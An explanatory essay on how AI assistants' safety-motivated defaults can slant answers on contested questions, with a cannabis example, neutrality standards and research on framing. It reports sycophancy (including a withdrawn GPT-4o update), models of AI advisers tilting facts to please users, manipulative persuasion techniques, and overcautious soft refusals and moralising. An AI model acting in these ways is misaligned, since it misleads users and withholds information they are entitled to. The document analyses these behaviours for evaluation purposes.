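# Telling harm prevention apart from viewpoint shaping in AI assistants' default answers

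## What a default is, and why safety and slant get confused

An AI assistant is a program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, that answers questions and carries out requests in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a system that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. Most people who ask an assistant a question name a topic but do not specify which consideration should come first, how confident the wording should be, or whether they want warnings. The assistant's *default* is what it does when neither the user nor the business deploying it has asked for anything else.

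Developers adopt some defaults to prevent harm, such as a health warning, a caveat about mixing medicines, or a refusal to explain how to make a nerve agent. On many topics, nobody objects to these *safety-motivated defaults*. But on *contested questions*, where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is unsettled, a default that protects some users can tilt the answer for everyone else. *Viewpoint shaping* means systematically shifting users' beliefs towards one side of a contested question when harm prevention does not require it. Whether a warning prevents harm or shapes opinion can depend on the conversation.

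### How an assistant acquires its defaults

After its initial training, a language model will continue a recipe, a sermon or a forum argument equally well. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on rated answers. The model produces several answers to one request, people or other models judge which is best, and an algorithm makes the model more likely to produce answers of the preferred kind. If raters, on average, give slightly better marks to answers that open with a caveat, the model will pick up that habit without anyone writing it down as a rule.

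Training on ratings can also give a model habits that nobody wanted. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company later traced part of the problem to a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. This failing is called *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to adapt its answers to what the user seems to believe.

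Written rules are another source of defaults. OpenAI publishes its rules as the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes Claude's constitution. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) separates hard rules, which no user or business can override, from defaults, which are the assistant's "best guess" when nobody has stated a preference. Tone and style can change on a hint, but only an explicit instruction overrides the defaults of truthfulness and objectivity. Anthropic works its rules into the model during training. The company says Claude uses the constitution to write artificial training examples, and *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) adds that the company uses it to rank responses. Anthropic also rewards the model for answers that fit a list of character traits. One trait, published in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025), is to answer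 so that nobody could identify the assistant as conservative or liberal.

The quickest way to change a default is to edit the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. A developer can rewrite it without retraining the model, and a business that builds a product on the model can add its own instructions. Anthropic found that the system prompt can substantially change Claude's answers on politics, but not reliably.

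An evaluator cannot infer an assistant's defaults from the published rules alone. OpenAI gives several reasons why its models depart from the Spec. Training lags behind changes to the text, can accidentally teach behaviour that contradicts it, and never covers every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in new situations. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six developers for compliance with their own developers' rules. The most compliant model averaged 84%. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79%, with lower scores on the rule against political manipulation.

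### One rule, two questions about cannabis

In a hypothetical case, a developer gives an assistant the rule "mention health risks when drugs come up", and a user asks how to take cannabis in a biscuit for the first time. The assistant warns that cannabis taken by mouth can take two hours to have an effect, and that people who feel nothing after 40 minutes often eat a second piece and end up with far too much. The user can act on this warning immediately, and it doesn't displace anything they wanted to know.

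Another user asks, "Should cannabis be legal for adults?" This user hasn't mentioned taking it, but the word "cannabis" still triggers the rule. The assistant might write Answer A with the rule in force and Answer B without it. The dependence figure is only for illustration.

> **Answer A.** Cannabis carries serious health risks. One user in ten becomes dependent, heavy use can bring on psychosis, and some people drive while impaired. Legalisation would expose more adults to these dangers. Some supporters claim that it might weaken the illegal trade and could perhaps raise some tax revenue.

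> **Answer B.** Supporters argue that legalisation weakens the illegal trade, raises tax revenue and spares adults a criminal record for a private choice. Opponents argue that it would expose more adults to impaired drivers and to psychosis, which heavy use can bring on. Nine in ten users do not become dependent.

Nothing in Answer A is false, but it differs from Answer B in four ways. The most obvious is that the risks come first and the case for legalisation comes in the last sentence.

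*Framing* takes two forms. *Equivalence framing* presents the same fact in different words, as when A gives the share of users who become dependent (one in ten) and B gives the share who do not (nine in ten). *Emphasis framing* stresses different considerations, as when A discusses the legal question only in terms of health, while B also covers crime, tax and personal liberty.

A also contains an *omission*, meaning it leaves out a relevant fact or argument while appearing to answer fully. It doesn't mention the argument about the criminal record, and a reader who had never heard it would have no reason to think anything was missing.

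Finally, *hedges* are words or sentences that lower the stated certainty of a claim or add a reservation to it. A puts "some supporters claim", "might" and "could perhaps" in front of the benefits but states every risk without hedging. B uses "argue" to hedge both sides to about the same degree.

Answer B isn't neutral either, because it opens with the supporters and states the figure in the more reassuring way. Any answer has to begin somewhere, so calling a text slanted means comparing it with something. The *baseline* is what an answer or its effect is compared with, such as no answer, an encyclopedia text or a rival answer. Answer A leans towards prohibition compared with B, but it might lean the other way compared with a leaflet from an anti-drug campaign.

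The rule could push an assistant further, into refusing. In a *hard refusal*, the assistant openly declines to answer. A *soft refusal* looks like an answer but deflects, moralises or withholds the substance. An example would be a paragraph on psychosis followed by advice to see a doctor, with no mention of the law. A user who gets a hard refusal at least knows to look elsewhere. OpenAI has acknowledged that silence can favour a side. An earlier Model Spec, quoted in Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*, contained the sentence "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda". OpenAI also gives an example of moralising that is close to the cannabis case. When a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, OpenAI counts it as a violation if the answer opens with ethical questions that the user must address first. The compliant answer mentions heavy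 regulation and provides the plan.

### Three questions that people run together

Arguments about answers like A tend to go badly because one person defends the health warning by its purpose while another attacks it for its effect, and both may be right.

An evaluator can study whether an answer leans politically by examining its text, without involving any readers. One method uses *matched prompts*, two requests that are alike except for the political side they concern or come from, such as "make the best case for legalising cannabis" and "make the best case for keeping it illegal". If one request yields three solid paragraphs and the other a few weak bullet points, the assistant treats the sides differently. Reading thousands of such pairs takes people a long time, so developers often use an *LLM grader*, a language model that scores another model's answers against written criteria. OpenAI's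 *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) points out that bias can lie in what an answer emphasises, excludes or implies even when each fact is correct, so checking facts is not enough.

**Do readers' beliefs move?** Answering this question requires human participants. Researchers usually assign them at random to read different answers, then ask for their opinions. The result is often reported as an *effect size d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of individual responses (a measure of how widely people differ). Suppose that support for legalisation, on a scale from 0 to 100, averages 47 among readers of A and 52 among readers of B, with a standard deviation of 25. Then d = (52 − 47) / 25 = 0.2. Even a carefully balanced text can change many people's opinions by showing them an argument they hadn't met before, and a heavily slanted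 one can change none if its readers have already made up their minds.

**Was the leaning needed to prevent harm?** If the assistant could have given another answer that protected people equally well and leaned less, the extra leaning was unnecessary. In the cannabis case, the health risks belong in the answer because they are a real part of the argument about legalisation. But the developer needs to justify putting them first, the lopsided hedging and the omission of the argument about criminal records. The developer can fairly reply that some people who ask about the law are thinking of trying the drug, and the assistant cannot tell which ones. But a sentence of safety advice at the end of Answer B might serve them just as well, and a trial that switches the rule on and off can test whether it does.

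Whether an answer leans toward one view, whether it changes the user's mind and whether it is justified are separate questions, and any combination is possible. If a user asks whether fasting is healthy and mentions signs of an eating disorder in passing, a good answer might lean hard against fasting, change the user's mind and be justified in doing both. Answer A might lean without changing anyone's mind and still be unjustified.

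The developer's intention doesn't settle any of the three. Whoever wrote the cannabis rule meant to keep people safe, but Answer A still leans. A developer who wanted to turn the public against legalisation could write a warning that readers ignore, or one that happens to prevent overdoses. Intention matters for assigning blame, but it is poor evidence about a text or its readers, and outsiders can rarely observe it.

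### What developers promise

OpenAI issued the current Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announces a reorganisation around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Harm minimisation and human agency conflict in the cannabis example, and *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) remarks that the five values conflict frequently. Most rules remain defaults that users and businesses can change, with firm limits only where people need protection, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). Objectivity is still one of the stronger defaults. Users may ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that wish from guesses about what they would like to hear, according to *OpenAI Updates Model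 Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026).

In the new text, OpenAI also wants the model to raise consequences that a user may have overlooked, but not to decide privately what someone "really" wants. According to the passage Mowshowitz quotes, deciding this for the user "undermines human agency" and risks paternalism. By that standard, the biscuit warning is welcome, but Answer A is harder to defend because it leaves out an argument the user might have wanted to weigh.

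OpenAI also promised in March 2026 that, in products it runs itself, such as ChatGPT, it will never use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity. Mowshowitz found the principles behind that commitment unchanged in October. The promise covers only intentional compromises, so a system message containing the cannabis rule would not break it, whatever its effect on the answers. The company concedes that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

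Anthropic has similar aims. It states in *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) that Claude should help people reach their own conclusions without steering them towards a viewpoint, and should treat opposing political views with equal depth and rigour. A more detailed list that Anthropic published in November 2025 covers several forms of slant in Answer A. According to this list, Claude should not volunteer political opinions, and should prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, be comprehensive as well as accurate, and set out several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. These standards apply on Anthropic's own platforms, but businesses that build on Claude can configure it to reflect their own values within Anthropic's usage policy. Anthropic also acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias or agreed way to measure it.

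### Why governments care

In the United States, the argument became one about public purchasing. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets two conditions for language models that federal agencies buy. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to be truthful and objective and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires that developers not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs unless the user prompted those judgments or can readily see them. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, said the order was aimed mainly at diversity, equity and inclusion. According to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025), the guidance that followed in December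 reads more like ordinary terms for a high-risk contract.

That guidance is *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the director of the White House budget office. New contracts must include the two principles, and agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. The memorandum exempts national security systems and does not regulate what companies sell to the public. It expires on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office extends it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles*.

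Vought's list of what agencies may request is useful to an evaluator. It covers system-level prompts, the types of output that safety filters restrict, and the results of vendors' own bias tests. An agency could therefore discover the cannabis rule. It is less clear whether the rule violates the ideological neutrality principle, because that principle depends on intention and the vendor would truthfully say it was thinking of health. The truth-seeking principle does not depend on intention, and the uneven hedges in Answer A might violate it.

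The European Union's AI Act also covers private products, but its threshold is much higher. Article 5, which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The distortion must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to cause it. A reader who is slightly less keen on legalisation after reading Answer A has suffered nothing of that kind, so most viewpoint shaping through default answers would fall well outside the ban.

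## Standards for judging whether an influence is legitimate

An experiment can show that people who read one answer end up less supportive of legalising cannabis than people who read another, but not that the influence was wrong. They may have underestimated a real danger that the answer corrected. Because a difference in average views doesn't show what harm prevention requires, the evaluator needs a separate standard for judging the influence. It is preferable to choose that standard before seeing the results, since the available standards disagree about even quite ordinary answers.

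### Every effect is a comparison

The size of an effect already depends on the choice of baseline:

> effect = average belief after the default answer − average belief after the baseline

In the earlier illustration, support for legalisation averaged 47 out of 100 among readers of the risk-first Answer A and 52 among readers of Answer B. If we add three more invented groups, the same Answer A has four different effects, depending on which group its readers are compared with.

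| Baseline | Average support after the baseline | Effect of Answer A (average 47) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer B | 52 | −5 |
| No answer | 50 | −3 |
| Encyclopedia text | 47 | 0 |
| Anti-drug leaflet | 41 | +6 |

A critic who compares A with B finds a slant against legalisation, while a developer who compares A with the encyclopedia finds none. Both calculations are correct. Recruiting more readers would make each figure more precise but wouldn't help anyone choose between them.

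The right baseline depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Comparing an answer with no answer measures the overall effect of asking the assistant, but it doesn't separate the effect of useful information from that of any slant. Comparing answers given with and without a particular rule isolates that rule's effect. An encyclopedia text is a useful baseline only if people already accept it as fair, because any slant in it affects the result. Some researchers use an unrelated conversation as the baseline. Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, describe an experiment in which the control group chatted with an AI about travel. This separates the effect of discussing a policy with an AI from the effect of chatting with one at all.

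A baseline labeled "neutral" needs scrutiny. In the opinion task of *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), the control chatbot was instructed to respond as a neutral US citizen who feels neutral about the topic. The partisan chatbots' effects were therefore measured against a language model's imitation of a neutral American.

The choice of baseline can change the conclusion of an experiment. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give away. Participants first stated which way they were leaning, then had no chat, a chat with an ordinary AI model, or a chat with a model instructed to be more sycophantic. The outcome was the gap between the final choices of people who had leaned opposite ways. With one task excluded because of a labelling error, the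 ordinary chat narrowed the gap by 0.24 standard deviations compared with no chat. The more sycophantic chat narrowed it by 0.04, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Someone who used no chat as the baseline would conclude that the extra sycophancy had no effect, but compared with the ordinary chat, it left people about 0.19 standard deviations further apart.

A baseline can also be set without readers, using the model's own best estimate. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) defines an answer as sycophantic if it lies closer to the user's prior belief than that estimate does, and exaggerated if it lies further away. If a user expects legalisation to leave cannabis use unchanged and the model's best estimate is a 10% rise, then "7%" is sycophantic and "13%" is exaggerated. The definition is clear, but an evaluator who sees only the "7%" needs another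 way to find out the model's best estimate.

An assistant's tilt towards the user's opinion doesn't prove that anyone rewarded it for agreeing. In Cheng and Reshidi's mathematical model, the company gains nothing from agreement itself and only wants its assistant to look as reliable on the user's topic as advertised. If users check every answer at the same rate, the company's best policy is to exaggerate. If they check surprising answers sufficiently more often than others, the best policy makes some answers sycophantic.

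### No change, equal treatment and accuracy

The simplest standard would be that a default answer should not change people's opinions. This is appealing when a handful of companies answer questions for a large part of the population, because even a small push in one direction could add up. It is also easy to test, because an answer passes only if it has no effect on opinions compared with giving no answer.

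But accurate information ought to change minds. If a voter believes that a policy costs ten times what it does, an answer that doesn't change the voter's view of the policy has probably failed. Kroner Dale and colleagues add that rewarding models for keeping views the same might lead them to stop users from changing their minds even when the users want to. An average change of zero can also hide a lot of influence. If half the readers move up by ten points and half move down by ten, the average doesn't change but the population polarises. Kroner Dale and colleagues propose judging influence against the opinion changes in deliberative polls, where citizens discuss balanced material, rather than against no change.

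A more promising standard is symmetry, which requires equal treatment of both sides of a contested question. An assistant that writes a vigorous case for legalisation should write an equally vigorous case against it. An evaluator can apply this standard without deciding who is right, so some audits define bias as inconsistency between matched prompts. Comparing answers also lets the evaluator detect double standards that can't be seen in any single answer.

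Treating two sides alike can mislead readers when the sides really do differ. Whether shops should be allowed to sell unpasteurised milk is a contested question about liberty, small farms and public health, but raw milk can carry dangerous bacteria that pasteurisation kills. An assistant that mentions infection when arguing for legal sale, and then looks for an equally alarming hazard in pasteurised milk, would mislead its readers. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, point out that the quality of information may also differ between political viewpoints, so insisting on balance can mean including worse information. They also warn of "both-sidesism", which presents less credible views as equally valid and gives readers the wrong idea of their standing.

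An evaluator can keep most of the benefits of symmetry by asking the assistant to treat equal cases equally. If it warns about infection from raw milk, it should warn just as readily about a comparable risk on the other side. But someone then has to judge which risks are comparable, and the reason for choosing symmetry was to avoid that kind of judgement.

Accuracy has the strongest claim to be a minimum condition for legitimate influence. A false statement about psychosis is a defect whichever way it pushes the reader, and people who disagree about drug policy can often agree on whether a figure is correct. An accuracy standard also allows an answer to favor one side when the evidence does, a case that a symmetry standard handles badly.

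Accuracy is insufficient as a standard because a writer can choose which true statements to include. Suppose there are six true and relevant considerations about legalisation, three on each side, and the assistant has room for three. All 20 possible selections are accurate, but none is balanced. One contains only arguments for legalisation, one only arguments against, and the other 18 split two to one. The choice of wording adds further possibilities. Answer A would pass a fact-check despite its missing argument.

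### Influence through reasons the user can inspect

Under a process standard, an influence's legitimacy depends on how the answer changes a reader's mind. Influence is legitimate if it works through reasons the reader can inspect and weigh, and illegitimate if it deceives the reader or bypasses their judgement.

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea for AI by defining two kinds of output that are likely to shape, reinforce or change what people believe, prefer or do. Rationally persuasive output does so by giving people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative output does so by exploiting mental shortcuts and biases or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Deception, which instils false beliefs, is a special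 case of manipulation, but an appeal to guilt can also manipulate someone without telling them anything false.

El-Sayed and colleagues also distinguish between harm from the process of persuasion and harm from its outcome. If an assistant uses only good evidence to persuade someone to eat more healthily and that person develops an eating disorder, the outcome is harmful even though the process was fine. They concentrate on process partly because outcomes vary so much between people. Persuading users to count calories can help one person and endanger another who is already underweight. An evaluator can look for manipulative techniques in a text without predicting what will happen to each reader, and people agree more widely that manipulation is wrong than they do about which outcomes are bad.

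They sort the techniques into six groups and rank the groups by risk of harm:

- Higher risk: deception and lack of transparency; manipulative strategies such as threats, gaslighting and fearmongering.
- Intermediate risk: seeming human; building trust and rapport, which includes flattery and sycophancy; altering the "choice environment", meaning the way a text or interface presents the options.
- Lower risk: personalisation.

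They describe the ranking as "not an exact science" and use it to decide which countermeasures to develop first.

Most of the questionable parts of Answer A fall under the choice environment. Its opening sentence about serious health risks may act as an *anchor*, an initial piece of information that people rely on too heavily. The dependence figure is an example of framing, and the omission of the criminal-record argument is an example of cherry-picking. A health warning could also fall into the higher-risk category if it became fearmongering. El-Sayed and colleagues define this to include exaggerating minor dangers through repetition and treating isolated incidents as trends. An assistant that raised psychosis in every paragraph about cannabis could fit that description even if its developer only wanted to be careful.

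This standard gives an evaluator something more specific to look for than a vague complaint of bias does, but it is difficult to apply. The paper concedes that the distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation is "hard to sustain in practice" because many conversations contain both. In its example, a fitness coach cites the proven benefits of exercise and shames the client's body in the same session. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds that researchers disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

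Part of the disagreement concerns intention. A default answer may influence people without anyone intending it to, and *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) asks how to evaluate cases where people are misled but no identifiable human intention accounts for it. El-Sayed and colleagues avoid this problem by defining manipulative output by its likely effects. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which builds on their framework and aims to make it measurable, describes manipulation as "deliberately circumventing or depreciating" people's capacity to reason. A careless health warning is hardly ever manipulation under that description, but it might be if the word "deliberately" were removed. The definition based on likely effects is more useful for auditing defaults because an outsider can test it.

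Omission is a harder problem, because readers of Answer A can inspect the reasons it gives but not the argument it leaves out. An evaluator also cannot object to selection and ordering as such. El-Sayed and colleagues accept that any exchange has to structure information somehow, and they consider only some ways of doing so manipulative, such as exploiting biases to hide the most relevant facts. To say which facts are most relevant to legalisation, the evaluator needs a view of what a fair answer would contain.

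### Approximating neutrality

Many people would judge whether an answer is fair by whether it is neutral. Fisher and colleagues define neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argue that no AI system can fully achieve it.

The theoretical part of the argument against neutrality comes from political philosophy. There is no neutral point on the political spectrum, because the moderate views between left and right are themselves a political position. Saying nothing isn't neutral either, since inaction favours whichever side is already stronger. Even the ideal of neutrality rests on values such as tolerance and civility, so it favours some outlooks over others. Nor could anyone verify that a system was neutral, because its consequences are uncertain and its makers' intentions are hidden.

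There are also technical obstacles to neutrality. The text a model learns from and the people who rate its answers have leanings. A model's answers also vary between attempts, so a model that was neutral on average could still lean in a particular conversation.

The missing midpoint need not be a serious problem for an assistant, because it can describe a left-wing, a moderate and a right-wing view without adopting the moderate one. The argument about inaction matters more for safety-motivated defaults, because a cautious developer is likely to assume that refusing takes no side.

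Fisher and colleagues adopt the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree. They propose eight ways of approximating it and rate each for utility, safety, clarity, fairness and user agency, meaning users' control over what information they get.

| Level | Approximation | What it involves | Falls short on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | Refusal | Declining to respond | Utility, user agency |
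| Single answer | Avoidance | Giving related information without answering directly | Clarity, user agency |
| Single answer | Reasonable pluralism | Presenting all reasonable viewpoints | Safety, clarity |
| Single answer | Output transparency | Labelling a biased answer as biased | Safety, fairness |
| Whole system | Uniform neutrality | Responding alike whoever asks and whichever side the topic favours | User agency |
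| Whole system | Reflective neutrality | Mirroring each user's own leaning | Safety, fairness |
| Whole system | System transparency | Publishing the system's known leanings | Safety, fairness |
| All AI systems | Neutrality through diversity | Offering many systems with different leanings | Safety, clarity |

None of the eight approaches does well on every criterion. Fisher and colleagues rate only refusal, avoidance and uniform neutrality as safe, and these are also the only three that fall short on user agency. The ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, but they may help explain why the argument about defaults persists. On this view, a developer who moves from refusing a contested question to setting out the reasonable positions gives up some safety.

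The best argument for this approach is that it replaces an impossible demand with several that a developer can meet and an evaluator can check. But the approximations conflict. Under uniform neutrality, a supporter and an opponent of legalisation should get the same answer, whereas under reflective neutrality each should get an answer that leans their way. A thoroughly sycophantic assistant could therefore meet the reflective standard. Mirroring a user's views is more defensible when the user has asked for it. *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* argues that companies should let users make informed, explicit choices about a model's political leanings instead of quietly personalising its political advice.

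Somebody also has to decide which questions call for several viewpoints. Fisher and colleagues tested models that have since been replaced, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on questions based on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They decided that the right response was to answer directly. GPT-4o did so in 65% of cases, while Claude presented several viewpoints in 69% and avoided the question in another 17%. The researchers attributed this to excessive caution. Someone who regards the scope of those rights as contested might call it balance, and the approximations alone don't determine which description is right.

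### An adviser that wants to please

*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show why mirroring a user's politics can do damage even if the user knows it is happening.

In the model, the AI has more information than the user about some fact that affects which choice is best. In the cannabis case, this might be how much legalisation would increase use. The user has a prior belief about that fact and a political preference, and the two need not match. A supporter of legalisation may privately expect it to increase use a lot. The AI's objective includes both accuracy and the user's perceived welfare, so it has an incentive to tilt its advice towards what the user would like to believe.

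The tilt changes the political content of the advice and makes it less responsive to the facts. In an extreme case, an adviser tells every supporter that use would rise "a little", whether the true figure is 5% or 15%, so the supporter learns nothing from hearing it. Sophisticated users anticipate the tilt and filter out its predictable part, but they cannot recover information that the AI never passed on. Users who underestimate the AI's incentive do worse because they mistake political accommodation for information. Their preferences then begin to distort their factual beliefs, which can lead to polarisation and radicalisation.

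Some of the model's results are less intuitive. Better-informed users receive more informative and less tilted advice. Greater sophistication can help users interpret advice but also make the advice worse. The political distortion matters least when preferences and prior beliefs coincide and most when they diverge, which runs against the usual worry about echo chambers. A supporter of legalisation who already thinks it is harmless is less exposed to the distortion than one who has doubts, perhaps because the doubter has more to gain from reassurance.

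A simpler model by Conlon and Schwardmann helps to show what makes Egorov and Sonin's pessimistic about sophisticated users. In it, the AI reports its evidence plus a fixed push in the user's direction. Take two users whose estimates start 20 points apart, and suppose that each gives the AI's message a weight of one half. Advice then changes the gap between them by

> ½ × [2 × (actual push − expected push) − 20]

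If the AI pushes each user by 3 points and both expect that, the gap between them shrinks by 10 points, as it would with no push. If they expect no push, it shrinks by only 7. The advice would widen the gap only if the push exceeded their expectations by more than 10 points. Here the AI's message moves one for one with its evidence, so users who know the size of the push can subtract it without losing information. In Egorov and Sonin's model, the message also becomes less responsive to the facts, which subtracting the push cannot fix.

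Egorov and Sonin show that an evaluator can infer how responsive an assistant is to the facts by varying users' stated preferences and prior beliefs independently of each other. This indirect method is useful because an evaluator cannot change the facts themselves, such as the real effect of legalisation, to see whether the assistant's advice changes.

A toy example, which does not come from their paper, conveys the idea. Imagine an assistant that estimates the rise in cannabis use by giving its evidence a weight of 0.7 and the user's expectation a weight of 0.3. It then takes off 2 percentage points for supporters of legalisation and adds 2 for opponents. The evidence points to a 10% rise, though the evaluator doesn't know that. The evaluator writes four versions of the question and gets these estimates:

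| | User expects no rise | User expects a 20% rise |
|---|---|---|
| User supports legalisation | 5% | 11% |
| User opposes legalisation | 9% | 15% |

In either row, a 20-point change in the user's expectation moves the estimate by 6 points, so the expectation has a weight of 6/20, or 0.3. If the weights on expectation and evidence add up to one, the evidence has a weight of 0.7. In either column, changing the political side moves the estimate by 4 points. A cruder test that compared only a supporter who expects no rise with an opponent who expects a large one would produce a 10-point difference, and we couldn't determine how much of it came from the expectation and how much from the politics.

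The calculation assumes that the two weights add up to one. An assistant that always answered "10%", whatever its evidence, would ignore the user's expectation, so the evaluator would wrongly conclude that it responded perfectly to the facts. A safety rule can produce this kind of answer by giving every user the same warning with the same emphasis. Egorov and Sonin's method also relies on a model in which the AI tries to be accurate and to please the user. The method suits the study of answers that shift towards what the user expects, but an evaluator who suspects that every user gets the same slant needs a different comparison.

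### Was the leaning necessary?

When a safety rule makes an answer lean toward one viewpoint, a necessity standard excuses the leaning only if every narrower rule would prevent less harm. A narrower rule makes answers lean less, for instance because it applies to fewer questions or adds a warning without displacing any arguments. American courts apply a similar test to many laws that restrict speech because of its content, asking whether a less restrictive law would serve the purpose as well.

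The necessity standard fits the definition of viewpoint shaping most closely, and it handles cases that the other standards cannot. For example, the one-sided answer about fasting, given to a user who shows signs of an eating disorder, fails both the no-change and symmetry standards, but it meets the necessity standard if a more even-handed answer would protect the user less well.

This example uses three invented rules for questions about cannabis. The leaning is measured as the drop in support for legalisation compared with the answer the assistant gives without a rule.

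| Rule | Leaning | Overdoses per 100,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 0 points | 30 |
| Risks first, as in Answer A | 5 points | 20 |
| Safety advice in a final sentence | 1 point | 20 |

The risks-first rule fails because the final sentence prevents as many overdoses with a fifth of the leaning. If the last figure were 22 instead of 20, the narrower rule would prevent slightly less harm, and the standard would allow all 5 points of leaning. Many people would accept a small shift in opinion about drug law to prevent two overdoses, but few would accept unlimited leaning for a tiny reduction in harm. The bare necessity standard sets no limit, so an evaluator has to add one by stating in advance how much leaning a given reduction in harm can justify.

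The standard also cannot work alone. The numbers in the "Leaning" column depend on the choice of baseline. The result also depends on which alternatives the evaluator thinks to try, so a rule can look necessary only because nobody has written a better one.

Measuring the harm may be the hardest part. A trial would need about 8 million conversations under each rule to detect the difference between 20 and 22 overdoses per 100,000 conversations, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding a real difference. It would also need a way to learn about overdoses that happen after the user closes the app. Only a developer has access to conversations on that scale. An outside evaluator will usually have to measure a substitute, such as whether readers remember the safety advice and can say what they would do with it.

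## Experiments on framing, order, omission and hedging in human-written text

Long before AI assistants, psychologists and political scientists tested how readers respond when a writer rewords a fact, moves an argument to the top, leaves one out or hedges a claim. Answer A differs from Answer B in all four ways, so comparing their readers can't show which difference affected them. Many of the older experiments change one thing at a time. They also give an evaluator some idea of how large an effect to expect, although the most famous results are a poor guide to its size.

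### The same fact in different words

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to choose between two programmes for fighting a hypothetical disease that would kill 600 people. One group of 152 students read that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another 155 students read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. They were told that 400 people would die for certain under the first, while the second had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would. In this group, only 22% chose the first programme.

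Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further life saved or lost matters a little less than the one before. If the reference point is 600 deaths, saving 200 people feels worth more than a third of saving 600, so people choose the certain option. If the reference point is no deaths, losing 400 people feels worse than two-thirds of losing 600, so they gamble.

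They also cite an unpublished study closer to health advice, in which a hypothetical vaccine cut the risk of a disease from 20% to 10%. People found the vaccine less attractive when it was described as effective in half of all cases than when it was described as fully protecting against one of two equally likely strains with the same symptoms.

With the certain option scored as 1 and the gamble as 0, the disease problem gives a d of about 1.2, which is very large. The dependence figure in Answer A is unlikely to have an effect close to that size. The two programmes save the same number of people on average, so students had little except the wording to decide by, whereas readers of Answer A have many other reasons for their views on drug law. The wording is also not quite equivalent, because "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, while the description of the gamble gives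 both outcomes. Kühberger (1995) completed the description of the certain option and found that the framing effect disappeared, so some of the effect may come from the omission.

In moral judgements, the average effect is smaller but still substantial. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments and found a d of 0.50 when different people read the positive and negative versions. It also found some publication bias, with journals more likely to print experiments that showed an effect, so the true average is probably lower. An assistant can avoid much of the problem by giving both halves of the figure, for example by saying that one user in ten becomes dependent and nine do not.

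### Stressing one consideration over another

Emphasis framing is harder to study because the versions differ in more than wording. In a 1997 experiment, Nelson, Clawson and Oxley showed students one of two television news reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally. Students who saw the report about free speech were more tolerant of the rally than those who saw the one about public order. But the free speech report may also have told viewers something they didn't know or hadn't thought of. Leeper and Slothuus argued in a 2015 working paper that information changes opinions more than emphasis does. If they are right, adding the missing criminal-record argument to Answer A would do more good than toning down its sentence about psychosis.

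Most early experiments showed people a single frame, which rarely happens in politics. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, Chong and Druckman (2007) tested competing frames on two issues, how to manage urban growth and whether an extremist group may hold a rally. They found that the quality of a frame mattered more than how often people encountered it. Opposing frames of similar strength tended to offset each other, but a strong frame could outweigh a weak one.

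This is a problem for an audit that only counts arguments. Answer A does include a case for legalisation, but only in one heavily hedged sentence, which is weak next to the strong health frame. Adding two more weak arguments would improve the count but do little to restore the balance.

*Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020), which gives the broadest estimate for politics, combined 138 experiments. Framing had medium-sized effects (conventionally, a d of about 0.5) on political attitudes and emotions. The effects were small in the more realistic studies with competing frames, and effects on behaviour were negligible. A default answer could therefore change what people say about legalisation without changing how they vote.

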